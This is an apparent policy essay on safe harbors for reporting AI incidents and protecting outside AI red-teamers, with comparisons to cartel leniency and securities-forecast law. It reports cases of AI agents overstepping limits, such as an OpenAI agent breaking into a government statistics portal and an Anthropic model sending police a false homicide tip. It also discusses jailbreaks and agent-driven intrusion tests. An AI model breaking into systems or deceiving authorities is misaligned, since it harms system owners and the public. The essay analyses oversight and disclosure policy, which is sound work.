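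Nathan Miller's *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement* (2009) uses the department's cartel cases from 1985 to 2005 to estimate the effect of the 1993 reform. The number of cartels discovered jumped after the reform and later fell below its pre-reform level, as one would expect if leniency first exposed existing cartels and then discouraged new ones. Miller's estimates imply that the detection rate rose by roughly 60% and that the rate at which cartels formed fell by about as much. Nobody can count undetected cartels, so these figures depend on his model of how cartels form and collapse.

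In 2004 Congress also limited a successful applicant's liability to private plaintiffs to single damages, if the applicant cooperated with them. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2011 that the number of applications had changed little, but that nearly twice as many successful applicants had revealed cartels the department did not already know about as in the six years before the law. This suggests that private liability can affect which companies report, though a comparison of two periods cannot rule out other causes.

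Leniency depends on cartel members racing to confess, because each knows that another could confess first. An AI incident often involves only one developer, so no other company is competing to report it first. If several developers found the same fault in their models, protecting only the first to report it would give the others a reason to hide it.

Since April 2022 an applicant has also had to prove that it reported promptly after discovering the crime. The department allows time for a preliminary internal investigation but has not set a fixed number of days. There seems to be no published estimate of how the condition affected applications. Applications had been falling in many countries before 2022, so comparing the years before and after would not isolate the condition's effect. The condition penalizes companies that wait to see whether anyone will catch them. But it may also leave a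 company that hesitated for a few months with no reason to confess, even if it knows about a cartel that is still operating.

### The Medicare breach and the false police tip

Two incidents in the summer of 2026 show how these conditions might work for AI. On June 19, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for the public health insurance scheme Medicare, and retrieved some non-public data. The agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by August 12, after reviewing billions of evaluation and training runs.

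OpenAI reported the breach to Services Australia on September 10 by emailing an address for cybersecurity tips from the public. Staff first looked at the email almost 36 hours later, and the prime minister's office did not hear of the breach until nine days after it was sent. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent saw patient records or personal information. The prime minister still complained that the company had taken "way too long" to reveal the breach, as Kobie reported in *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’* (2026).

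In the other, smaller incident, an Anthropic model filled in a tip form about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia, writing "I may have information regarding this case," according to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026). *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (Mitchell, 2026) dates the tip to July 18. It also relays reports that Anthropic discovered the tip more than two months later and that the tip did not seem to divert police resources. Anthropic told the police on October 7, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026).

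On the known facts, California's law would not have required a report of either incident, since nobody was injured and neither model is known to have deceived its developer in a way that raised the risk of catastrophe. The Medicare breach might count as a "loss of control" under the FRONTIER Act, which does not define the term. If so, OpenAI would have had to tell the US Department of Commerce, but not Services Australia. Neither measure requires a developer whose model breaks into a system to warn the system's owner, who is the one who can repair it.

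The table compares when each company told the affected agency with four existing or proposed deadlines. For OpenAI, the count starts on August 12, although the company may have discovered the breach earlier.

| Time allowed after discovery | OpenAI's last day to qualify | How late OpenAI was | Earliest discovery date that would let Anthropic qualify |
|---|---|---|---|
| 72 hours (FRONTIER Act) | August 15 | 26 days | October 4 |
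| 10 days (NASA's system) | August 22 | 19 days | September 27 |
| 15 days (California) | August 27 | 14 days | September 22 |
| 21 days (EPA Audit Policy) | September 2 | 8 days | September 16 |

OpenAI would have missed all four limits. If Anthropic found the tip after September 18, as the press reports imply, it would have met the 21-day limit and possibly some of the shorter ones.

Most of the delay came before OpenAI and Anthropic knew what had happened. OpenAI took up to 54 of the 83 days to find the breach, and Anthropic took at least 62 of the 81 days to find the tip. A deadline that runs only from discovery would not shorten these periods, and could reward a company for not checking its logs. NASA's system partly avoids this by also counting from when the pilot should have known. For AI, a more exact rule would set a time limit for developers to review what their agents do on the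 internet.

If developers had 30 days to find an incident and another 72 hours to tell the affected organization, OpenAI would have had to notify Services Australia by July 22, and Anthropic would have had to notify the police by August 20. Both companies would have been about seven weeks late. The 30-day limit is only an illustration, and regulators should shorten it as automated monitoring improves.

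### Conditions for protecting an AI report

It is not clear that fear of liability caused either delay. OpenAI had billions of runs to search, and Anthropic may not have looked at the right one. Both companies eventually came forward without a safe harbor. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes several kinds of incident and reports that the company notified every government agency involved and briefed the White House. Anthropic judged that these incidents had minimal impact, but it had already published accounts of more serious ones in July and September. These disclosures weaken the case for a very generous safe harbor, though a company may be less open about an incident that could cost it hundreds of millions of dollars.

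Lawmakers can restrict the use of a report against the company that filed it without protecting the conduct it describes. Under such a restriction, Services Australia could not have used OpenAI's email against OpenAI, but could have relied on its own server logs. This suits reports that the law already requires, where protection is mainly meant to encourage the company to include details that its lawyers would otherwise remove. The restriction should also cover private lawsuits, because the victims of a serious accident can use other evidence to prove their case. It should not apply to false reports, or the government could not punish a company for lying in one.

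Waiving penalties for the conduct makes more sense for near misses that no law requires a company to report, because the government may have no other way to learn of the fault. Services Australia had not discovered the breach in almost three months, and the Philadelphia police had no obvious way to tell that an AI model had written the tip. The waiver should cover government penalties but leave people free to claim compensation for any injury. The company should also have to fix the fault and let the regulator send an anonymous description to other developers, so that the warning reaches more companies than United's did in 1974.

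Some of the aviation conditions would need changes. An AI agent may break into a computer on purpose, in the sense that it tries several methods until one works, even though nobody at the company wanted it to. Whether an incident counts as inadvertent should therefore depend on what people at the company knew. If managers had seen agents break into other websites and still gave them open access to the internet, the next break-in would not be inadvertent. Similarly, a crime should disqualify a company from the waiver only if its staff knowingly took part. Unauthorized access to a computer is often a crime, so a broader exclusion could rule out the incidents regulators most need to hear about.

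NASA's requirement of five years without a violation would not work either. A pilot may make a few hundred flights a year, but a developer can run billions of tests, so almost every large developer would soon be disqualified. The EPA's rule against repeating the same violation is a better model. A developer could keep its protection after reporting two unrelated faults, but would lose it if it reported a fault, failed to fix it and then reported it again.

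A company that discovers an incident late should still gain something by reporting it. If all protection ended on day 30, a developer that found a break-in on day 40 would have as much reason to keep quiet as if there were no safe harbor. Instead, the developer could lose the waiver of penalties but keep the use restriction, as long as it reported within 72 hours of discovery. Based on the known dates, OpenAI would have qualified for neither. Anthropic would have lost the waiver, and would have kept the use restriction only if it had found the tip on or after October 4.

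The notice also has to reach someone who can act on it. OpenAI's email to a public inbox should not have been enough by itself, and a developer should have to keep trying until a responsible person confirms receipt. Governments can make this easier by publishing an emergency contact that is staffed at all hours. A US safe harbor would not have bound Australian authorities, so a developer that tells a foreign government about a break-in would still depend on that country's law for protection.

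## Protection for outside researchers who test AI models

A developer can report only the faults it knows about, and outsiders often find ones it missed. But an outsider who tests a model may break the developer's terms of use, and sometimes a hacking or copyright law. People who look for flaws in ordinary software have faced the same problem for decades. They now have several partial protections, which the main proposals for protecting AI researchers copy.

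### Hacking law and its exceptions

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 makes it a federal crime to access a computer without authorization or to exceed one's authorized access. Victims can also sue, but usually only if the intrusion cost them at least $5,000 within a year. The Act has no exception for research. For years, some prosecutors and companies argued that anyone who broke a website's terms of use had exceeded their authorized access.

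In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court rejected much of that argument. Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, took money to look up a license plate in a database that he was allowed to use for police work. The Court held that he had not exceeded his access, because that depends on whether a part of the computer is open to a person, not on why the person uses it. It did not decide whether a contract can close off part of a computer or whether only a technical barrier, such as a password, can.

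That gap matters for tests of AI models. Suppose a researcher with an ordinary account words a request so that a chatbot gives instructions it would normally refuse to give. The researcher has not opened anyone else's files, but the developer could argue that its safety filter is a barrier and that the researcher got around it. If the same trick made the chatbot reveal another customer's messages, the developer would have a much stronger case. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* notes a real case in which OpenAI accused the New York Times of hacking ChatGPT after the newspaper tested the model and sued for copyright infringement.

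In May 2022 the Department of Justice told federal prosecutors not to bring charges under the Act for good-faith security research. It defined such research as testing done solely to find or fix a flaw, in a way designed to avoid harm, with the findings used mainly to make products of that kind and their users safer. Looking for flaws to extort money from the owner does not qualify. Like the antitrust safety zone, the policy is only a promise about enforcement, and state prosecutors and private plaintiffs can ignore it.

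Companies use vulnerability disclosure policies to tell outsiders what they may test and where to report flaws. Some pay for reports through "bug bounties," and many promise not to sue. That promise can also weaken a hacking charge, because the owner has authorized the access, but it covers only the company's own systems.

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act creates a separate risk. It forbids bypassing a digital lock on copyrighted material, including software, even if nothing is copied. Copyright owners can sue, and willful violations for profit are crimes. Every three years the Librarian of Congress can exempt particular uses on the advice of the Copyright Office. The Librarian exempted security research in 2015 and widened the exemption in later rounds, but like all the others it lapses unless the Librarian renews it.

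| Protection | What it gives a researcher | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| *Van Buren* | Using permitted access for a forbidden purpose does not violate the federal hacking law | Access to closed areas; lawsuits for breach of contract |
| Department of Justice policy | Federal prosecutors should not bring hacking charges over good-faith security research | State prosecutions; private lawsuits; a change of policy |
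| Company disclosure policy | The company's promise not to sue, if its policy includes one | Prosecutors; other companies; often, loss of the researcher's account |
| Section 1201 exemption | Permission to bypass digital locks for security research | Hacking and contract claims; supplying tools that break locks |

Even a weak contract claim can burden researchers. In 2023 the social media company X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that had published critical research on the platform, partly for breach of contract. A federal judge dismissed the case in March 2024 and found that X was trying to punish the group for its speech, but by then the group had spent eight months defending itself. A graduate student facing the same complaint might withdraw the research.

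### The failed request for an AI research exemption

In 2023 a petitioner asked for a section 1201 exemption that would let researchers investigate bias in generative AI. Supporters also wanted it to cover research on other harmful behavior. According to guidance from HackerOne, which runs bug bounties for other organizations, the chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee urged the Copyright Office to protect research on AI safety. The Librarian of Congress refused the exemption in October 2024.

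Researchers had complained about suspended accounts, limits on the number of requests and terms of service that forbade their tests. The Copyright Office found that section 1201 had not caused these problems. Developers impose the restrictions through their control of the service, and could keep them even if Congress repealed section 1201. It was also doubtful whether typing an unusual prompt bypasses a digital lock.

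The refusal was a fair reading of the Office's narrow powers. An exemption would have prevented one kind of lawsuit but would not have restored anyone's account. The next round of exemptions is due in 2027, and a similar request would probably fail again unless its supporters can describe useful tests that do require breaking a lock. Researchers might need to do that to examine a model that a manufacturer has locked inside a device.

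### A legal and a technical safe harbor

In March 2024, Shayne Longpre of MIT and 22 co-authors had already proposed a remedy for the developers' own restrictions. They compared the policies of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta, Midjourney and Cohere. Several had bug bounties or safe harbors, but these mostly covered traditional security flaws, such as ways to break into an account. They generally did not cover jailbreaks (prompts that bypass a model's safeguards) or tests for hate speech and misinformation.

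Enforcement was hard to predict. Only Google and Inflection gave users any explanation of how they had enforced their policies, and the group found evidence of an appeals process only at OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney. The group knew of researchers who had lost accounts at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney. One of them, the artist Reid Southen, had tested whether Midjourney's image generator plagiarized existing work. Midjourney suspended him repeatedly without warning, and each time he lost the money he had paid for the account. It also blocked credit cards and email addresses, which made new accounts hard to open.

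*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* described several ways in which fear of suspension changed research:

- Researchers waited for someone else to test a model first, then copied whatever that person had got away with.
- They chose milder subjects, such as text instead of disturbing images.
- They shared findings privately with friends because they were unsure what they could publish.
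- They concentrated on models such as Meta's Llama, which they could download and run without an account.

Longpre added in a talk, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, that some researchers feared hurting their chances of getting jobs at the companies. The evidence for these effects comes from informal conversations among the co-authors and their colleagues, which, as they acknowledged, leaves out people who were too afraid to start. This evidence shows that the problem exists but not how much research the public has lost.

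The proposed legal safe harbor is a company's promise to take no legal action against good-faith researchers who follow its disclosure policy. The company would treat their work as authorized under the hacking law, make no section 1201 claim and waive any terms that forbid the tests. If someone else sued a researcher, the company would make it known that the research was in good faith. None of this would prevent a criminal prosecution. That is a serious gap for tests of whether a model produces sexual images of children, since creating them can be illegal even for research. A company cannot give legal permission for such tests, but in November 2025 the British government proposed to let authorized testers carry them out.

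The technical safe harbor covers researchers' accounts. A company would make all reasonable efforts not to penalize good-faith researchers, and would restore any account it had suspended by mistake. It would also promise not to restrict research merely because the results might hurt its interests. This second safe harbor would probably matter more to most academics, because developers rarely sue them but can close an account in seconds. A researcher may rely on the same account for all their other work.

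In early 2024, Meta and Anthropic both reserved "final and sole discretion" to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith. Longpre's group thought the most important condition of a legal safe harbor was removing that power, because a company could otherwise withdraw protection from anyone who embarrassed it. The group preferred that researchers be judged afterwards, in court if necessary, by whether they had followed published rules.

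"A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" suggested two kinds of independent review to protect researchers' accounts. Universities or nonprofits could approve researchers in advance, give them access and answer for any misuse. The University of Michigan had already acted as an intermediary for research on Meta's social media data. Or researchers could start work without approval and appeal to an independent reviewer if the company suspended their accounts. Advance approval gives researchers more certainty, but a company could choose only friendly universities. The appeals system is open to more people, but a researcher may lose months of work while waiting for an answer.

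OpenAI responded to an early draft by extending its safe harbor to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research," but did not make clear exactly which tests qualified. Three members of the group, Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, then took the idea to policymakers. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (2024), they pointed out that Congress encourages companies to protect security research but not yet AI safety research.

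### What companies and the EU have adopted

A year later, Klyman, Longpre and colleagues found in *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) that no major developer offered comprehensive protection for outside evaluation. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, which Longpre and a larger group published in March 2025, extended the original proposal by calling for standard forms for reporting flaws, company disclosure programs that cover more than security, and a shared system for sending each report to everyone it concerns. A jailbreak that works on one developer's model often works on others, so a researcher who reports it to only one company leaves the rest exposed.

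In January 2026 HackerOne (2026) launched a standard safe harbor for AI research that its customers can adopt. Customers who adopt it promise to treat good-faith AI testing as authorized, not to sue over it, to grant limited exemptions from their terms of service, and to support a researcher whom someone else sues over authorized work. The safe harbor, which CyberScoop described as building on the Department of Justice's 2022 policy, extends similar protection to research on unwanted behavior that is not a security flaw.

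HackerOne's guidance also addresses two weaknesses in earlier company promises. Under the guidance, a company should not decide alone whether research was in good faith, and it may not remove protection retroactively. If the company and the researcher disagree, they should look to best practices and standards. That is better than letting the company decide, but HackerOne does not appoint anyone to settle the disagreement. Adoption is voluntary, and a company still chooses which of its systems researchers may test.

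The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, goes further for some evaluators. The code is voluntary, but a developer that signs its safety chapter agrees to give independent outside evaluators free access to its most capable models and not to retaliate against them, legally or technically, for testing the models and publishing their findings. The evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse confidential user data, endanger public safety or use findings as threats. They must also follow the developer's disclosure procedure, but the developer normally cannot delay publication by more than 30 business days.

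This comes close to combining Longpre's two safe harbors, since suspending an account over a critical result would be technical retaliation. But the developer still assesses applications for access, using criteria it publishes. Someone who finds a fault through an ordinary account does not clearly qualify.

Anthropic's current terms show how much discretion developers can keep. In bug-bounty rules published on May 7, 2026, Anthropic promises not to sue people who research and disclose security flaws in good faith. It reserves "final and sole discretion" over who meets that test, though it will generally presume good faith if a researcher follows the rules. Jailbreaks and harmful outputs are outside the program. Anthropic asks people to report them to a separate email address, but a researcher who does so cannot count on the promise not to sue. Anthropic also does not promise in the rules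 to restore suspended accounts.

Those rules replaced a disclosure program that Anthropic (2026) closed the same day. HackerOne's records listed the old program as covered by its standard safe harbor for security research, but the program's own terms let Anthropic make the final decision on whether a researcher had acted in good faith. A researcher who relied on HackerOne's safe harbor badge could have discovered this only in a dispute. Such a badge is useful only if the company also removes any terms that contradict it.

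Both versions contain a form of grandfathering, in which a flaw reported before a rule change stays subject to the old rules. But the protection depends on the date of the report, not the date of the test. If a researcher tests a system on May 1, the rules change on May 7 and the researcher reports a flaw on May 10, the new rules apply. This penalizes people who take time to check their findings. A developer should instead protect any test that followed the rules in force on the day of the test.

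Developers are often more generous to testers they select. Anthropic has run a separate bounty for model safety, at first by invitation only, and later offered up to $15,000 for certain jailbreaks of a new safety system. In October 2026 it gave researchers from METR, an independent evaluator, the same access to internal systems as employees (Abdullahi, *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*, 2026). With this access, METR can find faults that nobody could detect through a public account. But invited evaluators need the developer's continued cooperation, so they are a poor substitute for outsiders who can test a model without permission.

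### Conditions and how people could abuse them

Any protection for outside researchers needs conditions, or a criminal could escape the consequences of an attack by calling it research. The conditions also have to limit a developer's ability to use them to suppress an embarrassing finding.

Advance registration helps a developer tell researchers from attackers, but it also lets a dishonest developer apply stricter filters to researchers' accounts, much as Volkswagen's diesel cars reduced their emissions when they detected an official test. The developer could also reject applicants who had criticized it. Registration should therefore be optional for ordinary tests. For tests that seek dangerous biological or hacking instructions, a university or another independent body could check the researcher and hold the account without telling the developer who was using it. An attacker might still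 use a university's credentials, but the university would have good reason to check its users if it were held responsible for their misuse.

The scope of a safe harbor determines what people test. If it covers only break-ins, researchers have good reason to avoid testing for dangerous outputs. Longpre's group wanted it to cover testing for all the undesirable behavior that a developer's usage policy forbids. A criminal could abuse such a broad scope by collecting a thousand working scam messages and calling it a fraud test. To prevent this, the safe harbor should protect researchers only while they gather what they reasonably need to demonstrate a fault. Developers could also remove a product from the scope as soon as they heard that someone had found a problem with it, so any such change should apply only to tests that begin after the developer announces it.

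Limits on harm need precise wording. The Department of Justice requires researchers to avoid harm to individuals or the public, and IBM's version of the definition (2025) adds harm to IBM itself. That is reasonable if it means damage to IBM's computers, but a company with similar terms might argue that bad publicity is harm. A safe harbor should therefore state that accurate criticism is not harm. Personal data needs a stricter rule. A researcher who comes across it should stop, report it and delete any copies, as Longpre's group proposed. An attacker might claim to have found 10,000 records by accident, but that would be hard to believe if the logs recorded the attacker continuing after the first few.

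A disclosure period gives the developer time to fix a fault before the public learns of it. In 2023, researchers got ChatGPT to reproduce parts of its training data, including people's contact details. They told OpenAI on August 30 and published on November 28, 90 days later. Ninety days is the usual period in computer security and the one Longpre's group suggested. The EU code's limit of 30 business days, or about six weeks, suits AI somewhat better because developers replace their models often. After 90 days, a developer may already have released a new model with the same fault.

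Anthropic's bounty rules don't limit how long researchers can be made to wait before disclosing a flaw. Researchers may not tell anyone else about it until Anthropic gives written permission, although they may report similar flaws in other organizations' services. Anthropic says it supports publication and wants only to coordinate the timing. But a less cooperative company could use the same wording to block publication indefinitely by not replying. A fixed waiting period that starts when the researcher reports the flaw would prevent this.

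Confidentiality can also keep warnings from people who need them. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gives selected organizations its Mythos model to look for flaws in software. It originally required these partners to keep their findings inside the program. In May 2026 it let them share findings with regulators, software maintainers and the public, according to Quartz (2026). The partners must still follow responsible-disclosure standards, so they may have to wait before publishing some flaws.

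Some findings are still dangerous when the deadline passes. If someone discovers a prompt that makes several models explain how to grow a virus, publishing it could help a terrorist even after one developer has blocked it. The researcher could publish how often the safeguard fails and in which models, and give the prompt only to the developers and a government testing body. A developer might then call every embarrassing result dangerous. The EU code makes this somewhat easier, because it allows a longer delay if publication would materially increase a serious risk. An independent expert should decide whether to grant the delay. If the expert grants it, they should set an end date and let the researcher publish everything else in the meantime.

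Independent review of suspensions is hard because malicious users greatly outnumber researchers. Suppose a developer suspends 10,000 accounts in a month, 50 of which belong to researchers. If everyone appeals, and the reviewers restore 90% of the researchers but also 5% of the others by mistake, they restore 45 researchers and about 498 malicious users. Now suppose appellants must give their real names, explain the purpose of their tests and hand over their notes, and that this deters all but 200 of the malicious users and none of the researchers. With the same error rates, the reviewers restore 45 researchers and only 10 malicious users. Requiring evidence can therefore help more than making the reviewers slightly more accurate. The reviewers should not share the names and notes with the developer, which could otherwise use appeals to learn about unpublished work.

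### The dispute between Cathedral and Anthropic

Most of the same conditions apply to Cathedral's dispute with Anthropic, although it involved ordinary business systems rather than a model. Cathedral is a cybersecurity startup founded only months earlier by four former staffers of the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's defunct cost-cutting office. On October 26, 2026, it announced that its AI agents had found ways into Anthropic's internal systems in under 12 hours. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that the test took place under Anthropic's disclosure program.

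Cathedral said the agents had reached salary details, job offers, meeting transcripts and internal messages. Anthropic confirmed access to a "limited set" of sales, personnel and IT systems, including business contacts and some basic user account records. It said Cathedral had not reached customers' conversations with its Claude models, source code or model weights. Yildirim reported in *Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic* (2026) that Anthropic also accused Cathedral of breaking the program's rules by not disclosing the full extent of its activity. Cathedral replied that it had kept its data access to the absolute minimum, in line with best practices for security research.

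Both statements could be true, because Cathedral might have followed normal professional practice and still have broken one of Anthropic's rules. Under Anthropic's terms, Anthropic alone decides whether Cathedral loses its protection for that. Under HackerOne's guidance, the two sides would first try to agree, and then look to best practices. The table applies the main conditions to the companies' public statements.

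| Condition | Anthropic's rule | Public statements | Evidence that would help settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | The closed program excluded other companies' systems; the May 2026 rules do not repeat that sentence | Cathedral used weaknesses in software from other companies | The bounty's list of systems; any permission from the software companies |
| Access to data | Only the minimum needed to prove a flaw; no keeping of data | Cathedral says it met this standard; Anthropic confirms that some records were accessible | Logs of what the agents opened and copied |
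| Full report | Researchers must report any data they reach by accident | Anthropic says Cathedral did not disclose all its testing | A comparison of Cathedral's report with both companies' logs |
| Publication | Anthropic must first confirm in writing | The Washington Post reviewed a draft of Cathedral's report | Dated messages between the companies |

Scope is the least certain of these. Anthropic could promise not to sue over its own systems, but it could not make that promise for its software suppliers. HackerOne's safe harbor for AI research likewise covers only systems that the adopting company owns or controls. GitHub's bounty terms partly address this problem. Before GitHub passes details of a report to another affected company, it asks that company to promise not to take legal action against the researcher. This protects people who report a flaw, but it would not authorize them to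 break into the other company's systems.

The condition on data is clearer in principle. A researcher can often prove that salary records are exposed by opening one record, or by listing file names without opening anything. Cathedral's claim of minimal access is convincing if its agents did no more than that, but not if they copied hundreds of private messages, even if nobody at Cathedral read them. We can't tell which happened from the number of kinds of information the agents reached.

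AI agents make this condition harder to enforce. A human tester may notice a salary file and stop, whereas an agent can open hundreds of files before anyone looks. Researchers who use agents should have to set limits in advance, such as a maximum number of records, and have a person approve anything beyond them. They should also keep complete logs, which would make an accusation like Anthropic's much easier to check. Without these requirements, a researcher could leave an agent running and describe everything it did as inadvertent.

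Anthropic's complaint about incomplete disclosure may be the most serious. A developer cannot repair every weakness or warn everyone affected if a researcher conceals part of a test. But "full extent" could mean anything from a hidden copy of personal data to a few failed attempts that Cathedral thought too trivial to mention. Anthropic also said that Cathedral had spent days trying and failing to break into its software directly. An independent reviewer should remove protection from researchers who deliberately conceal access to data, but allow them to correct minor omissions. Otherwise a company could use any small mistake in a long report to justify a lawsuit.

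Identifying the testers might have prevented some of the confusion. Anthropic's rules require researchers to use a special email address for accounts they create and to mark their requests with their HackerOne name. Anthropic said its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day (Tangermann, 2026, *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours*). Blocking a live intrusion is reasonable whoever is behind it, and even a strong technical safe harbor should permit a temporary block. The harder decision is whether to restore a researcher's access after a review. A researcher who tests models for a living would need that access back, though Cathedral may not have.

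Neither company is a neutral judge. Cathedral, which had raised $160 million, sells cybersecurity and could attract customers with a dramatic report. One of its founders, Gavin Kliger, had reportedly played a part in the Pentagon's falling-out with Anthropic. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, so it had a reason to play down the breach. If good faith depended mainly on motive, the two sides could argue for months about each other's interests. A reviewer can make much more progress by comparing logs, messages and dates with rules that both sides knew beforehand.

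The publication rule also needs a deadline. The suppliers of the flawed software have other customers who need a warning, but naming the software before a repair is ready could help criminals. Public accounts in October did not identify the suppliers or the specific flaws, which was sensible if repairs were still under way. Under a fixed disclosure period, Cathedral would report to Anthropic and the suppliers at the same time and could publish when the period ended. Anthropic or a supplier could ask Cathedral to postpone particular details, but neither could keep the whole affair secret by refusing to answer.

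## The securities safe harbor for company forecasts

Anthropic accused Cathedral of leaving things out of its report, and a reviewer would have to decide how complete the report needed to be. American courts have faced a similar problem since 1995, when Congress passed the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act. The Act protects companies from investor lawsuits over forecasts that turn out wrong, and one way to qualify is to publish a "meaningful" warning with the forecast. Judges still disagree about what makes a warning meaningful.

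Before the Act, a company that missed its own forecast could expect a lawsuit from investors who said its executives had known the forecast was wrong. Companies often settled even weak cases because settling cost less than searching their files and preparing witnesses. Supporters of reform argued that the threat of these lawsuits kept executives from making forecasts and so left investors with less information.

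### What the Act protects

Under the U.S. Code, forward-looking statements include projections of revenue, profits and spending; management's plans for its products; and the assumptions behind any of these. "We expect to sell 10,000 cars next year" qualifies, but "our factory passed its inspection" does not, because it describes a past event. An AI company's plan to release a model in the spring would count, but a claim that the model had passed its safety tests would not.

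The safe harbor applies only to private lawsuits, so the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, can still bring a case over a protected forecast. It covers companies that already file regular reports with the SEC. Congress excluded forecasts made in connection with an initial public offering, in which a company first sells shares to the public. This exclusion makes sense because investors have few earlier reports to check the company's forecasts against. Congress also excluded forecasts in formal financial statements and forecasts by companies that had broken the antifraud laws in the previous three years.

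### Two routes joined by "or"

A company can qualify by identifying a statement as forward-looking and adding "meaningful cautionary statements identifying important factors" that could make the result differ materially from the forecast. It also escapes liability if the investors fail to prove that the person who made the forecast, or the executive who approved it, actually knew that it was false or misleading. Proving recklessness is not enough. Congress joined these routes with "or", so a company needs only one of them. Congress also protected forecasts too trivial to matter to investors.

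| Warning | Investors prove actual knowledge | Investors cannot prove actual knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Meaningful | The warning protects the company | Both routes protect the company |
| Inadequate | The company has no protection | The lack of proof protects the company |

Suppose a chief executive forecasts sales of 10,000 cars but privately expects 6,000. The press release warns that a battery shortage could cut production, which is in fact the main danger. A former employee then gives investors an email containing the lower number. If a court literally reads the "or" between the safe harbor's warning and knowledge tests, the warning protects the company despite the email. The company would lose that protection if Congress had written "and".

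The literal reading is practical because it lets a judge decide whether to dismiss a case at the start by comparing the forecast with its warning, without anyone searching the company's emails. If what executives knew always mattered, investors could ask for those emails in every case. But the literal reading also lets some executives mislead investors on purpose.

Not all courts have accepted that consequence. Latham & Watkins' *Second Circuit Wades Into the PSLRA Safe Harbor* (2010) discusses courts that required companies to satisfy both routes, including the federal appeals court for Texas and neighboring states in 2009. Other judges followed the literal wording but became stricter about the warnings.

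### Baxter's unchanged warning

*Asher v. Baxter International* (2004) is the best-known example. In November 2001 Baxter, a maker of medical products, forecast that its 2002 revenue would grow by a percentage in the "low teens". It repeated the forecast until July 2002, when disappointing results sent its shares from $43 to $32. Investors said Baxter had known about several problems, including the closure of two plants that made its cheapest dialysis products and a sterility failure that cost more than $10 million.

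Baxter had published a long warning that listed interest rates, competition, manufacturing capacity, product test results and many other factors, and mentioned particular Baxter products. A trial judge thought the warning was enough and dismissed the case.

The appeals court in Chicago reversed that decision. Judge Frank Easterbrook accepted that the warning was not just boilerplate that could apply to any company, and that a company need not predict exactly what will go wrong. But the court could not tell whether Baxter had named the main risks it faced when it made the forecast. Its warning had not changed when the plants closed or when the sterility failure occurred. Investors were therefore entitled to see internal documents before a judge decided whether the safe harbor applied.

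The Act imposes no duty to update an old forecast. But Baxter kept repeating its forecast as the company's circumstances changed, so a warning that might have been adequate in November could have been inadequate by spring.

Easterbrook saw a deeper problem with the word "meaningful". Companies need the safe harbor only when investors can plausibly say they were misled, and those investors can nearly always say the warning should have been better. He suggested that Baxter could have informed investors better by forecasting a range, such as growth of 8% to 18%, and giving the chance that growth would fall below 10%. But he did not require this, because more detail about Baxter's troubles could have helped its competitors, and a heavy disclosure burden might have led companies to stop forecasting.

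The decision alarmed companies because it sent the case into the expensive stage of litigation that Congress had wanted to avoid. Washington Legal Foundation's *Baxter International Inc. v. Asher* (2005) said the decision "eviscerates" the law. The Supreme Court declined to hear Baxter's appeal in March 2005. Two years later, a lawyer at the firm Paul, Weiss wrote that fears of the safe harbor's demise had not come true. The foundation and the lawyer both had an interest in strong protection, so the lawyer's reassurance is somewhat more persuasive than the foundation's alarm.

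### American Express and the second route

*Slayton v. American Express* (2010) shows that a company can win even when its warning is inadequate. In May 2001 American Express reported a $182 million quarterly loss on risky bonds and related investments, and said it expected total losses for the rest of the year to be "substantially lower." In July it announced a further loss of $826 million.

The company had warned that the market for such bonds might deteriorate and cause more losses. According to Paul, Weiss (2010), the appeals court in New York found this warning so vague that it was close to boilerplate. In effect, the company had told investors that it would lose money if its portfolio deteriorated. It had also used the same language in earlier filings, before it learned of new problems.

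American Express still won because the court read "or" literally. Executives had heard that the investments would probably deteriorate further, but the investors had not pointed to facts suggesting that anyone believed the new losses would exceed $182 million. The court called it a close case. Because the company won despite its useless warning, the decision gives executives who expect to win on the second route only a modest reason to write better warnings.

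The judges also found Congress's instructions hard to follow. According to the legislative history, courts were not supposed to examine what executives were thinking. But a court must decide which risks were important at the time, and the company's internal knowledge is often the best evidence of that. The judges suggested that Congress clarify the point, but they did not have to resolve it themselves because the warning was so poor.

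Later courts have narrowed the gap without reading "or" as "and". In *In re Harman International Industries* (2015), the appeals court in Washington let investors sue an electronics maker over its forecasts. They alleged that the company had warned its products might become obsolete when it already had a stock of outdated navigation devices. A warning that something might happen can mislead if it has already happened. Under this reasoning, the car executive would lose protection if the battery shortage had already begun, but perhaps not if the executive only lacked faith in the forecast.

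### More forecasts and longer warnings

The safe harbor seems to have encouraged companies to issue forecasts. *The Impact of Securities Litigation Reform on the Disclosure of Forward-Looking Information by High Technology Firms* (Johnson, Kasznik and Nelson, 2001) compared the forecasts of 523 computer and pharmaceutical companies before and after the Act. In the first year afterwards, more of these companies issued sales or earnings forecasts, and the average number per company rose. The technology boom could explain some of the increase, but the increase was greater among companies at higher risk of a lawsuit, as one would expect if the Act was responsible.

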